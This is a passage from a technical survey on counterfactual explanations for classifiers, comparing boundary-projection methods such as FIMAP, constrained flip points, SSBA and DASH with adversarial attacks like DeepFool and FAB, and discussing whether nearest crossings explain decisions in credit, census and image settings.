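An attribution gives each feature a share of the responsibility for a decision. One common choice is the gradient at x, which describes how the margin changes close to x. The boundary may be some distance from x, where the gradient is different, so another choice is to compute the gradient at the nearest boundary point.

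The ellipse f = a² + 4b² − 4 shows the difference. At the starting point (1, 0.5), the gradient is (2, 4), so b counts twice as much as a. At the nearest crossing, (1.111, 0.832), the gradient is (2.22, 6.66), so b counts three times as much. Once the nearest crossing is known, this attribution needs no further computation, because the shortest ℓ2 change is parallel to the gradient at its end point. Here the change is (0.111, 0.332), also in the ratio one to three.

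We can also divide the gap itself among the features by multiplying each feature's change by its average slope along the way. For the loan applicant, this gives 3 × 1.2 = 3.6 for income and 4 × 1.6 = 6.4 for debt, which add up to the gap of 10. On the ellipse, where the gap is 2, a contributes 0.23 and b contributes 1.77.

These shares, like the shortest change, depend on the units. They may also be unstable. Image classifiers have many very different crossings at almost the same distance, so two good searches could produce quite different pixel rankings.

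### A network that produces the change

Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues, in *FIMAP*, train a second network to output the change directly. They don't assume access to the gradients of the model they explain, so they first train a substitute that imitates its decisions. Then they freeze the substitute and train a generator, which takes an input x and returns a change g(x). For inputs that should move into the target class, training minimises

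−ln s(x + g(x)) + λ|g(x)|²

where s is the substitute's probability for the target class and λ is a weight that keeps the change small. After training, an explanation takes one pass through the generator.

For a categorical feature such as occupation, the generator outputs a probability for each category and draws one, since adding a number would make no sense. The draw uses a smooth approximation (the Gumbel-softmax) so that gradients can pass through it during training. Each changed category adds a fixed penalty.

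Chapman-Rounds and colleagues compared FIMAP with LIME, which fits a linear model to a classifier's outputs on randomly altered copies of the input. On a two-feature test problem with classes shaped like interlocking crescents, the two methods gave nearly identical directions for most points. They report that FIMAP is about ten times faster than LIME, or about 100,000 times faster excluding fixed overheads.

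The generator never checks that its change flips the decision, and a single λ cannot suit every input. In the loan example, suppose the substitute imitates the bank perfectly, with probability 1/(1 + e^(−f)) for approval, and the generator minimises its objective exactly. With λ = 0.625, an applicant 2 units from the boundary lands exactly on it. An applicant 4 units away moves only 3.6 units and is still refused, while one who is 1 unit away moves 1.2 units, farther than necessary. The direction is right in all three cases. FIMAP is therefore better suited to ranking features than to advising people how much to change, and even the ranking is reliable only if the substitute imitates the classifier well.

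### Constrained flip points

*Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2020) restricts the search to chosen features and calls the result a constrained flip point. When only one feature is free, the crossing can be found by trying each value if the feature is categorical, or by bisection or a similar one-dimensional search if it is continuous. With k free features, the same optimisation software solves the problem with k unknowns, so the task is the same as restricted projection but uses a different solver.

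To audit a single decision, the auditor first finds the closest flip point. The auditor then repeats the search, allowing only some features to change: first each feature alone, then each group of features that share a unit, such as all those measured in months, and finally any other set of interest.

#### A credit-risk decision

The first audit used credit records published by FICO and a network that uses 20 features to classify people as good or bad risks. The network rated the first person in the data a bad risk. The closest flip point for that person changes five features.

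| Feature | Actual value | Fractions allowed | Counts must be whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age of accounts, in months | 84 | 105.6 | 111.2 |
| Accounts in good standing | 20 | 24.1 | 24 |
| Months since last missed payment | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Accounts opened in the last year | 1 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Share of revolving credit in use, % | 33 | 19.4 | 8.5 |

Requiring whole numbers changed the continuous features as well, so rounding the first answer would not have produced the second.

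No change to a single feature, however large, could flip this decision, which the person couldn't learn from the closest flip point. Of the 190 possible pairs of features, 29 could flip it, and 13 of those included the time since the last credit inquiry. The result for single features is easy to check by trying each feature's whole range, but the result for pairs depends on the search not having missed a crossing.

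The unrestricted search seems to have missed a closer crossing, unless the printed thresholds are wrong. Among the successful pairs, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary list an average account age above 96 months together with more than 20 accounts in good standing. Both changes are smaller than those for the same features in the table, where three other features change too. Allowing more features to change can never lengthen the shortest change, so the unrestricted search should have found a crossing at least as close as this pair's.

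#### Flaws in a default predictor

For a second network, which predicts whether credit-card clients will miss their next payment, the audit looked at a 24-year-old woman with a bill of $3,913 and a credit limit of $20,000. The network predicted that she would default. Changing any one of four features could reverse this:

- a credit limit of $118,040
- a payment of $24,750 two months ago, instead of $689
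- "other" as her level of education
- a current bill of −$2,310,000

A client who owes nothing can't default, so a bill of zero should have been enough to change the prediction. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary point out that the training data had no examples from which the network could have learned this rule. The network's 81.8% accuracy on test data gave no hint of the problem. The failure at zero is more serious than the exact figure of minus two million, which means little because it is so far from any real bill that the network's output there is practically arbitrary.

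#### Race and income

The third network predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The audit examined a 25-year-old Black man who had left school after 11th grade. The network gave a probability of 0.9989 for the lower income, and changing his race altered this by at most 0.0007. A probability this close to 1 barely changes even when the margin changes noticeably, so a fall of 0.0007 means the margin has shrunk by about 7%.

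| Education | Race | Age at the closest flip point | Weekly hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to change | Black | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| Free to change | Asian | 29.9 | 42.3 |
| Fixed at 11th grade | Black | 41.9 | 44.3 |
| Fixed at 11th grade | Asian | 32.4 | 42.4 |

All four flip points also change his marital status, family role and occupation. As long as education can change, race makes hardly any difference. With education fixed, he would have to be 17 years older if he is Black but only 7 years older if he is Asian. An unrestricted search would not have shown this difference, because it changes his education instead. But the evidence concerns only one man, and a similar difference could arise if the search stopped at a poor local minimum in one of the four cases.

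Flip points for whole groups are less sensitive to a single bad search. Among people from Mexico, the closest flip point was male for 40% of the women and female for fewer than 1% of the men. In their earlier study of the same census data, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found that the closest flip point changed female to male for 11% of the people with lower incomes and male to female for 0.2%. They also used principal component analysis to find the combinations of features that account for most of the variation among the changes. A master's degree and capital gains stood out in moves to the higher income.

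#### Moving the boundary

An auditor who finds an unwanted dependence can use the same flip points to reduce it. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary removed 70% of the clients under 35 from the default predictor's training data, which made age the third most influential feature. They then took flip points whose age differed from the client's in the suspicious direction, gave them the client's label and added them to the training data. After retraining, age ranked 11th, and accuracy rose from 80.83% to 80.9%. The ranking is also based on flip points, so this test doesn't show independently that the network treats young people more fairly.

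### Constraints in real tables

The flip point in the FICO table is poor advice. Reducing the months since the last missed payment from 2 to 0 means missing another payment. Raising the average account age by 27 months takes more than two years, and longer if the person opens a new account. One of the successful pairs involves lowering an external credit score from 55 to below 29.2.

A change is actionable if it respects the constraints on what the person can do. Pal and colleagues use four kinds of constraint in their benchmark of counterfactual methods.

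| Constraint | Example from their data | How a search can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attribute | Race, sex and age in the census data | Equal upper and lower limits |
| One-way change | Monthly income may only rise | Lower limit at the current value |
| Bounds | No value outside the range in the training data | Limits at the ends of the range |
| Category | Exactly one occupation | Replace the whole category at once |

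The first three become an interval for each feature, and the interval differs from person to person. Categories don't fit this scheme. A table usually represents an occupation by one column per job, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. A projection step treats these columns as ordinary numbers, so it may return a person with 0.7 in the clerk column and 0.3 in the farmer column.

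Distance also doesn't reflect how hard it is to change a category such as a person's job. Pal and colleagues scale every continuous feature to run from 0 to 1. Changing jobs alters two columns by 1 each, so it counts as twice as large a change as moving income across its entire range in the ℓ1 norm, and as an equally large change in the ℓ∞ norm.

Choosing the constraints involves judgement. In the census data, Pal and colleagues keep age fixed but allow education to rise, although people get older while they study. In COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, they let age increase. None of the constraints links one feature to another. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary warn that changing income while holding a correlated feature such as net worth constant may produce a flip point with little meaning.

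### Sampling the boundary

If we already have many boundary points, we can apply constraints simply by discarding the points that violate them. *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (Sin and Toutounchian, 2025) uses this approach on medical and other data, with a method called SSBA.

1. Draw random pairs of training examples, one from each class, that the classifier gets right.
2. Bisect the line between the two examples to find a boundary point.
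3. Discard every boundary point that violates a constraint or differs from the person in a fixed or categorical feature.
4. Return the closest point that is left, moved slightly past the boundary.

The method needs only labels, so it works with any classifier and cannot get stuck on a vanishing gradient. Sin and Toutounchian report ℓ2 distances 5% to 50% shorter than those from the software packages DiCE and Alibi on four datasets, one of which is a set of 20 points they made for illustration. They did not compare SSBA with boundary projection.

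The filter in step 3 can discard nearly all the boundary points. Bisection between a smoker and a non-smoker gives a point with an intermediate smoking value, which matches no real person. A boundary point normally survives only if both examples share the person's value in every fixed feature. With five independent yes/no features whose answers are equally common, one pair in 1,024 meets this condition. Pairs in which both examples match the person's exact age are rarer still.

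If no point survives, SSBA holds all categorical features fixed and lets each continuous feature vary by up to 20% of its value. It then looks for the point in this range closest to the boundary. A feature whose value is zero can't change under this rule, and the range may not contain a crossing.

### DASH

DASH (Pal et al., 2026), a method meant for ReLU networks, uses projection steps but applies the constraints to every point it tries. Each round generates candidates in several ways.

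1. Change one feature at a time. From the network's weights, DASH computes the fastest rate at which each continuous feature could possibly change the margin. Dividing the gap by this rate gives a length below which no change can be enough. DASH tries 1 to 32 times that length, as well as the feature's two limits. For a categorical feature, it tries every permitted value.
2. Take projection steps from the most promising candidates so far, at an eighth of the calculated length up to 32 times that length. Some versions change only the 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 features with the steepest slopes.
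3. Linearize the margin at a candidate, but measure the move from the original input x₀. This is the projection from x₀ that FAB mixes into its steps and that SuperDeepFool uses to correct its direction.

DASH clips every candidate to the person's limits before evaluating it. It stores the closest target-valid candidate and carries up to 16 of the others into the next round, ranked by the distance already covered plus an estimate of the distance remaining. After at most ten rounds, it shortens the best change by bisection, leaving the categories as they are.

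In the example f = 3a + 4b − 10, with b limited to 1, DeepFool never reached the boundary because it clipped after projecting. DASH also clips the first projection from the origin, (1.2, 1.6), to (1.2, 1), where f is −2.4. But in the next round it tries changing a alone. The fastest rate for a is 3, so the calculated length is 2.4/3 = 0.8, and the candidate is (2, 1), the nearest legal crossing. In a deep network, the calculated rates are far higher than the actual slopes, so the basic lengths are too short. The multiples up to 32 help compensate.

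Pal and colleagues repeated 900 of their queries without the moves from x₀. DASH still found a valid answer every time, but the share of answers within 5% of the best known distance fell from 95.6% to 90.1%, and on HELOC, which has the same credit features as the FICO data, from 92.4% to 78.2%. There was no loss in the ℓ1 norm, where changing a single feature is usually best. So measuring from the original input matters for tables as well as images, provided the shortest change involves several features.

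### The benchmark

The main test covers four datasets: Adult (census data), COMPAS (reoffending), and Give Me Some Credit (GMC) and HELOC (both loans). For each dataset, Pal and colleagues trained three networks at each of five depths: 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers. They chose 50 people per network and searched in three norms for each person, for 9,000 cases in total. A search counts as successful if its answer is target-valid, actionable and at most 5% longer than the shortest valid change found by any of the ten heuristics.

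| Method | Valid answers | Within 5% of the best | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.061 s |
| PGD with bisection | 93.6% | 41.1% | 0.298 s |
| Wachter | 93.0% | 37.5% | 1.583 s |
| FAB | 33.1% | 32.1% | 0.014 s |
| FMN | 45.9% | 30.7% | 0.156 s |
| NICE | 98.9% | 14.6% | 0.023 s |
| DiCE | 94.5% | 8.0% | 0.001 s |
| Growing Spheres | 74.1% | 8.0% | 0.014 s |
| DeepFool | 10.8% | 5.2% | under 0.001 s |
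| Greedy | 93.6% | 4.8% | 0.001 s |

PGD with bisection searches for the smallest radius at which PGD succeeds. Wachter is the penalty method that much of this literature builds on. NICE copies values from the most similar training example that received the desired decision, and Greedy changes one feature at a time along the gradient. Pal and colleagues wrote their own versions of all nine competing methods.

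The yardstick includes DASH's own answers, so a method could score well merely because all the others are poor. A comparison with exact solvers removes most of this doubt. Where a solver certified the optimum, DASH was within 5% of it in 99.0% of the cases in the ℓ1 norm, 95.9% in ℓ2 and 92.3% in ℓ∞. The solver also proved that no actionable change flips the decision in 12 of the 9,000 cases. DASH can't prove this, so when it finds no change, the person doesn't know whether one exists.

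### Why DeepFool and FAB broke the constraints

DeepFool and FAB flipped the decision in at least 90% of cases on every dataset. But on Adult, COMPAS and GMC, only 1.5% to 29.6% of their answers were valid. The rest flipped the decision but broke a constraint, for example by changing a fixed attribute.

The reason, described in the appendix, is that Pal and colleagues gave most of the other methods each person's limits, but gave FAB only the general range of each feature and DeepFool no limits at all. Neither method had information about which features are fixed or may move in only one direction, or the repair step for categories that PGD and FMN had. An invalid answer from either method is therefore not evidence about whether projection works under constraints.

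For GMC, the omission was easy to avoid. That dataset has no categorical features, so intervals can express all its constraints. FAB's projection already accepts an upper and a lower limit for each feature. In the ℓ1 norm, FAB's answers on GMC were valid in 1% to 27% of cases, depending on the network's depth. If FAB had been given each person's own limits, every point it tried would have been actionable. Adult and COMPAS would also need a way to handle categories, such as a separate search for each combination or DASH's swaps.

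When FAB's answers were valid, 97% of them were within 5% of the best distance. This somewhat overstates FAB's performance, because these are the cases in which the constraints made no difference. If the nearest crossing without constraints satisfies them, it is also the nearest crossing with them. HELOC is a fairer comparison because it has no fixed or categorical features and only three features with a one-way constraint. There, FAB's ℓ1 answers were valid in at least 96% of cases at every depth. On the 158 HELOC cases with a certified optimum, FAB came within 5% of it in 98.7% and DASH in 96.2%.

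The benchmark therefore shows how a projection method performs when it doesn't account for the constraints. Pal and colleagues did not test a version of FAB that does, so the results don't show how such a version would compare with DASH. Even among DeepFool's valid answers, only about half were within 5% of the best, which fits its tendency to overshoot and to drift off course on curved boundaries.

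### Where DASH loses

The benchmark has 60 combinations of dataset, norm and depth. DASH had the highest success rate in 36 of them, tied in 3 and lost in 21. Fourteen of the losses were on HELOC, where DASH lost to FAB in the ℓ1 norm and to PGD with bisection in the other two norms. The other seven were on GMC. Neither dataset has categorical features. COMPAS does, and DASH had the highest success rate in every combination on that dataset.

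Two further tests had more features. In PBMC3k, a network classifies blood cells by the activity of 50 genes, and the task is to get a cell classified as a monocyte by changing only 16 of them, each in one permitted direction. DASH succeeded in about 71% of the cases in the ℓ1 norm, compared with 29% for the next method. In ℓ2 and ℓ∞, PGD with bisection succeeded every time, and DASH in 69% and 76%. (A version for graphics cards did somewhat better, with 76% and 87%.)

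In the other test, each method looked for the smallest change that turns a handwritten 3 into an 8, with the pixel range as the only constraint. The table gives the share of images on which each method came within 5% of the best.

| Norm | FAB | DASH |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 98.7% | 45.3% |
| ℓ2 | 99.3% | 60.7% |
| ℓ∞ | 97.3% | 59.3% |

FAB was also far faster, with a median of 0.17 seconds per image in the ℓ1 norm against 62 seconds for DASH. Trying each feature separately is worthwhile for a table with a dozen columns, some of them categorical, but probably wastes most of the computation on an image with 784 pixels. Pal and colleagues suggest relying more on gradient steps for such data.

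## Whether the nearest crossing explains the decision

An attacker can use the nearest crossing to fool a classifier, and a refused applicant is expected to accept the same crossing as a reason for the refusal. It isn't obvious that one calculation can serve both purposes.

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed treating such points as reasons. In their version, every feature that the explanation doesn't mention stays unchanged. An applicant could use the explanation to understand the decision, contest it, or change something and apply again. Wachter and colleagues stress that the explanation describes only what the decision-maker believes, which may be false. For example, if a lender trusts Capricorns, "we would have approved you if you were a Capricorn" correctly explains a refusal.

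### Distance with a penalty

To find the point, Wachter and colleagues minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x′ is the new input, y′ the desired score and d a distance. They raise the weight λ until the score is close enough to y′. Because the search can stop at a local minimum, they start it from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as additional explanations.

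They suggest the ℓ1 norm for d, with each feature's change divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of its values from their median. Changing a feature that varies a lot between people then adds less to d, and the ℓ1 norm keeps the explanation short.

They tried several distances on a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race, coded 0 for white and 1 for black. The table shows the changes that would have given one student an average predicted grade.

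| Distance | Values allowed for race | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual values | | 3.3 | 28.0 | 1 |
| ℓ2, unscaled | Any number | 3.5 | 28.1 | −0.3 |
| ℓ2, unscaled | 0 or 1 | 5.3 | 28.9 | 0 |
| ℓ2, scaled by standard deviation | 0 or 1 | 3.4 | 33.4 | 0 |
| ℓ1, scaled by MAD | 0 or 1 | 3.3 | 33.5 | 0 |

A race value of −0.3 is meaningless, and a grade average of 5.3 is off the usual four-point scale. The last row gives a usable explanation, which is that the network would have predicted average grades if the student had an exam score of 33.5 and were white. This shows that the prediction depends on race, which gives the student grounds to contest it. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not rule out that race influenced the decision, because each counterfactual describes only some of the dependencies.

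Wachter and colleagues knew that attackers already used such searches. They cited DeepFool's definition of a perturbation and called it "a counterfactual by a different name". But they argued that attacks mostly spread small changes over many features, which makes a poor explanation. They added that the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, and a counterfactual should describe a possible world as well as a close one. They thought counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for images until researchers could better describe which images are possible.

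### When the counterfactual method and DeepFool agree

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the two calculations for a linear score f(x) = w·x + c. They used the squared ℓ2 distance and put the weight, here called μ, on the distance instead of the score:

(f(x + r) − s)² + μ|r|²

where s is the target score. The minimum is at

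r = (s − f(x)) w / (μ + |w|²)

DeepFool's step is −f(x) w / |w|², and the counterfactual's step also runs along w. If the target s is zero, the two steps differ only by the μ in the counterfactual's denominator, so the counterfactual stops short of the boundary and approaches DeepFool's point only as μ approaches zero. A target beyond the boundary can offset this shortfall. For f = 3a + 4b − 10 at the origin, μ = 5 and s = 2 give exactly DeepFool's point, (1.2, 1.6).

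The paper states a different condition, s = 0 and μ = |w|²/(|w|² − 1), because its simplification of the solution drops a factor of 1/μ. In the example, this μ is about 1.04 and leaves 4% of the gap open. The correct condition also supports the paper's main claim, since the two methods still agree in the limit.

For other settings, Pawelczyk and colleagues prove an upper bound on the distance between the two results:

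‖ (s − f(x))/μ · (I − wwᵀ/(μ + |w|²)) + f(x)/|w|² · I ‖ · |w|

Here, I is the identity matrix, wwᵀ is the matrix of products of each pair of slopes, and the double bars mean the largest factor by which the matrix inside them can stretch a vector. The table compares this bound with the actual distance in the example when s = 0.

| μ | Counterfactual | Distance from DeepFool's point | Upper bound |
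|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | (0.60, 0.80) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | (1.00, 1.33) | 0.33 | 8 |
| 1 | (1.15, 1.54) | 0.08 | 48 |
| 0.1 | (1.20, 1.59) | 0.01 | 498 |

As the two answers converge, the bound grows without limit. The matrix also stretches vectors perpendicular to w, although neither method changes the input in those directions. A bound this loose is hard to violate, and Pawelczyk and colleagues report that no result in their experiments violated it.

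Their other experiments are more informative. They trained a logistic regression and a network with hidden layers of 18, 9 and 3 units on each of the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit datasets. For each person, they ranked the features by how each method changed them, then computed the rank correlation between two methods, which is 1 if the rankings are identical. They also compared C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method, with NAE, an attack. Both search only among inputs that a generative model can produce.

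| Data and classifier | Wachter and DeepFool | Wachter and Carlini–Wagner | C-CHVAE and DeepFool | C-CHVAE and NAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Adult, network | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| COMPAS, network | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The counterfactual method C-CHVAE agrees closely with the attack NAE but much less with DeepFool, another attack. For logistic regression, the agreement between Wachter's method and DeepFool follows from the formulas, so only the neural network results test whether the two methods agree.

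Two features of the set-up make agreement more likely. A rank correlation ignores the size of the changes. Pawelczyk and colleagues let every feature change to make the comparison fair, whereas a usable explanation would hold race and age fixed. In the DASH benchmark, DeepFool was not given such constraints and violated them in most of its outputs.

### From linear models to deep networks

In a ReLU network, the formulas are exact if the whole move stays within one linear piece. This is more likely in a network with 30 hidden units than in an image classifier. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network described earlier, the gradient could change direction sharply well before the nearest crossing.

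On a curved boundary, the two methods also aim at different points. Where the penalised objective is smallest, its derivative is zero:

(f(x + r) − s) ∇f(x + r) + μr = 0

This makes r parallel to the gradient at the end point, which is also the condition for the nearest crossing. DeepFool does not enforce this condition. In the earlier ellipse example, the exact minimum of the penalised objective approaches the nearest crossing as μ shrinks, while DeepFool stops at a different point.

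A counterfactual search that converges properly on a deep network should therefore end up closer to SuperDeepFool's answer than to DeepFool's. The results for linear models don't extend to the outputs of particular algorithms on deep networks, but researchers in both fields are still looking for the smallest change that flips the decision, whatever the shape of the boundary.

### Features that mean something

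Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that the two problems are formally the same. They ask why the solution looks like an explanation when the input is a loan application and like a malfunction when it is a photograph, and they argue that neither of Wachter and colleagues' reservations accounts for the difference. Changing few features is not enough to make an explanation, since the one-pixel attack changes a single, visible pixel and explains nothing. Adversarial images can also occur in the real world. People see manipulated images all the time, and some adversarial images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera.

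They answer that the changed features must mean something to the reader. People can reason about income and debt, but not about the redness of one pixel. A counterfactual that identifies race or age as the reason for a hiring decision still explains the decision, even if it only gives the reader a reason to reject it.

Browne and Swift argue that the decisions of networks that work on pixels can't be explained until someone can interpret the hidden units. They imagine being told that a network classified an image as a building because its hubcap unit had a value of 0.32, and that it would have classified the image as a car if the value had been 0.87. Researchers have found a unit that responds to various sports balls, but also one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

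Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, objects that people also attack classifiers whose features are meaningful. In his example, a loan applicant gets her loan by claiming two more pets than she has. He argues that if meaningful features were what distinguished counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples, researchers who attack tabular data would use the existing counterfactual methods, but Ballet and colleagues developed a new method.

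This shows that meaningful features can't separate explanations from attacks, but not that "two more pets" fails to explain the refusal. The applicant learns from it that the bank's classifier counts pets, which she can contest. The bank can disclose the same point as an explanation, and the applicant can use it as an attack by lying about her pets. Browne and Swift are right about what a reader needs, but that is a condition on explanations that attacks can also meet. Freiesleben's argument from the new attack method is rather weak, because LowProFool differs from counterfactual methods mainly in how it weights the features.

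### The true label and the closest point

Freiesleben instead defines a counterfactual as the closest input that receives a different decision, whether that decision is right or wrong. He defines an adversarial example as an input that the classifier gets wrong and that lies within some distance ε that suits the attacker, even if it isn't the closest.

To show that counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ, he imagines a classifier that is never wrong. It has counterfactuals, since the closest image to a picture of a 3 that it reads as a 9 really is a 9, but it has no adversarial examples because it never misclassifies an image. The argument is sound, and it suggests why image classifiers produce so many adversarial examples. Nearly all possible images are unlike the training data, so a search for a close image of another class will probably find one on which the network is unreliable.

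Freiesleben considers closeness the less important difference, but it matters for boundary projection. Suppose a bank's explanation changes an applicant's gender as well as her income, although changing her income alone would have flipped the decision. The applicant would wrongly conclude that gender mattered. Extra changes like this can appear whenever a search stops at a point that isn't the closest. The flip point in the credit-risk audit may be an example, since it changed five features although smaller changes to two of them were apparently enough. Freiesleben therefore warns against generating explanations with methods that only step along gradients, since these methods, which include DeepFool, don't guarantee the closest point.

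Freiesleben's main criterion depends on a true label, which may not exist. Browne and Swift point out that when a bank or a court acts on a prediction, the prediction determines the outcome, and no independent fact can show it to be wrong. If they are right, no loan application could be misclassified, and the applicant with the invented pets would not be an attacker under his definition, which covers only inputs that have a true label.

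A bank wants to know whether an applicant would repay, and inventing pets doesn't change that, so if the original refusal was right, the new approval is wrong. But nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid, let alone a hypothetical applicant with $16,000 less debt. Freiesleben acknowledges that true labels are often hard to obtain or unknown. He suggests instead calling a change adversarial if it flips the decision through features that have no causal influence on the outcome. This test would classify the invented pets as adversarial, but it requires knowing which features affect repayment.

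What the explanation is about matters more to the applicant than the dispute about names. Freiesleben distinguishes explanations of the model from explanations of the real process it models. Any crossing, even one made of pixel noise, gives a true statement about the model, and a nearest crossing also shows how small a change is enough to flip the decision. But the statement may be impossible to understand, or may not hold outside the model. These are separate problems, and the proposed remedies address them with different success.

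### Allowing only readable changes

The simplest remedy is to use the restricted projection, with the allowed set S limited to features that people understand. This makes the explanation readable, but the change it requires may be too large to be useful. If her debt stayed the same, the refused loan applicant would need about $33,300 more income, an increase of more than 80%.

Another student in Wachter and colleagues' table shows that an explanation can be easy to read but impossible to act on. She is white, with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. An exam score of 34.9 would have given her an average prediction. The unscaled ℓ2 search found that a grade average of 8.4 with an exam score of 20.6 would have done the same. If the network is roughly linear between these points, an exam point adds about 0.034 to her predicted score and a grade point about 0.086. At those rates,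 if she can't retake the exam, her grade average would have to reach about 9.3, more than twice the top of the usual scale.

Restricting which features can change can also hide what the classifier relies on. If the bank allows only income and debt to change, the applicant won't learn from the explanation that the classifier also considers pets.

Features chosen for their meaning may still not be the ones a reader would choose. Freiesleben cites a review by the psychologist Byrne, which reports that people imagining their own counterfactuals tend to change things that were exceptional, recent or under someone's control, and prefer to imagine better outcomes. No norm in this literature measures these tendencies directly, though weights on the features could approximate some of them. The review covers counterfactuals that people produce, so it is only indirect evidence about which computer-generated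 explanations would help a reader.

For images, the readable features would have to come from inside the network. Freiesleben considers measuring distance in one of its last layers, where units sometimes correspond to parts of objects. He doubts that this would be enough, partly because many units respond to several unrelated things. He also points out that people can hardly tell an adversarial image from the original, so even a distance that matched human judgement perfectly would rate the two as close, and the search would still find the adversarial image.

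### Staying close to real data

Another remedy is to require that the result resemble real data. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (2024) includes this requirement in its distinction between counterfactuals and attacks: counterfactuals should be realistic examples with visible changes, while an attack's invisible changes may push an image away from the classifier's training data.

C-CHVAE enforces realism with an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an input into a short code z and a decoder G turns codes back into inputs. The method searches for the smallest change δ to the code for which the classifier gives G(z + δ) a different label. If the decoder has learned the data well, every candidate looks like a real case.

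*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) applies the same idea to handwritten digits and photographs of celebrities. Ordinary gradient searches on pixels tend to produce adversarial examples, so its method attacks a compact representation of the image instead. Given a set of image descriptions, the method also scores how much each described attribute changed. This partly answers Browne and Swift, because it gives readers named attributes without requiring anyone to interpret the classifier's hidden units.

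Requiring the change to be realistic makes it longer, as any restriction does. Suppose that among the bank's customers with circumstances like the applicant's, debt falls by $2,000 for every extra $10,000 of income. To stay on that line, she would need $26,300 more income and $5,300 less debt. This change has a length of 2.68, compared with 2 for the nearest crossing, but it would make her similar to customers the bank has already seen.

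Realism does not separate explanations from attacks either. An attacker may well prefer a realistic input because it is less conspicuous. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that C-CHVAE and NAE solve the same problem if they use the same encoder and decoder and no feature is protected. This partly explains the correlations of 0.90 to 1.00 between them, since the experiments gave both methods the same autoencoder.

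The more serious drawback is that the explanation now depends on a second model, the decoder. It can't show a change it never learned to produce, even if that change would strongly affect the classifier's output. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues warn in *Counterfactual Training* (2026) that a search can produce plausible counterfactuals even when the classifier is also highly vulnerable to implausible ones. A reader who sees only the plausible ones would overrate the classifier.

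### Changing the classifier

If a classifier reacts to meaningless changes, an accurate explanation will include them. Freiesleben suspects this happens with images because the network has not learned the robust concepts that people use. If so, fixing the problem would require a different network rather than a different search method.

Adversarial training may make the nearest crossing a better explanation, since it makes a network less sensitive to small perturbations. Altmeyer and colleagues cite earlier findings that counterfactuals are more meaningful on more robust models, and that plausible ones are almost trivial to generate for groups of adversarially trained networks. Such networks also have flatter boundaries, which make projection steps more accurate.

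Altmeyer and colleagues go further and use counterfactuals themselves in training. Each round of their method works as follows.

1. Draw some training examples and pick a different target class for each.
2. Search for counterfactuals by gradient descent, as Wachter and colleagues did.
3. Store unfinished counterfactuals from along the way as adversarial examples.
4. Compare each finished counterfactual with a real example of the target class.
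5. Update the network so that it classifies the training data correctly, resists the adversarial examples and has counterfactuals that resemble the real examples.

They report that this made counterfactuals up to 90% less implausible and improved robustness to attacks. An advantage over C-CHVAE is that the final explanation needs no decoder, so it still comes from the classifier alone.

The training can also protect a feature that people can't change, such as age, by making the classifier less sensitive to it. The restricted projection shows why this helps. If the slopes are 3 for age and 4 for debt, holding age fixed makes the shortest change 25% longer. If training reduces the slope for age to 1, the increase is only 3%. In the experiments, the change needed to reach a counterfactual with protected features shrank by 19% on average. But if age helps predict repayment, making the classifier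 less sensitive to it may reduce accuracy.

Retraining the classifier doesn't help an applicant whom the old one refused, because an explanation from the retrained classifier describes a different decision. It also takes more computation because every round of training includes a counterfactual search, although Altmeyer and colleagues limit this computation by using only a subset of the examples. A more robust classifier may also require applicants to make larger changes, because its boundary is farther away. A larger, more visible change makes a better explanation for a photograph, but an applicant would have to make that change.

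### When one change causes another

Wachter and colleagues' definition holds all other features constant, but in practice features often change together. Suppose the loan applicant can earn more only by retraining, and that every extra $10,000 of income brings $5,000 of new debt. Her margin rises by 3 for the income and falls by 2 for the debt, a net gain of 1, so she needs $100,000 more income instead of $33,300. If retraining brought $7,500 of debt per $10,000 of income, no raise would be enough. If she instead used half of each raise to pay off debt, she would need only $20,000 more income.

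The projection is simple to correct once the effects of each action are known, but knowing them is the hard part. The correction replaces the gradient with a total for each action a person could take. The total is the sum of the slopes of all the features the action affects, each multiplied by the size of the effect. For income in the first case, it is 3 − 4 × 0.5 = 1.

Realistic data don't show how changing one feature would affect another. High earners may have large debts because banks lend them more. A generative model would learn that pattern, but it doesn't follow that this applicant would borrow more after a raise. Altmeyer and colleagues set limits only on single features and call this a simplification, since older people may also have more education. For images, *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) proposes using causal knowledge to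 guide an adversarial search. Freiesleben doubts that causal models are the right way to describe individual pixels.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because accurate ones are hard to build and harder to explain to a lay reader. Also, one important use of counterfactuals is checking a form for mistakes, where it is sensible to assume that features change independently, because a typing error in the income doesn't change the debt. For that purpose, the nearest crossing can be what the applicant needs, since a crossing $100 away gives her a reason to check the figures.

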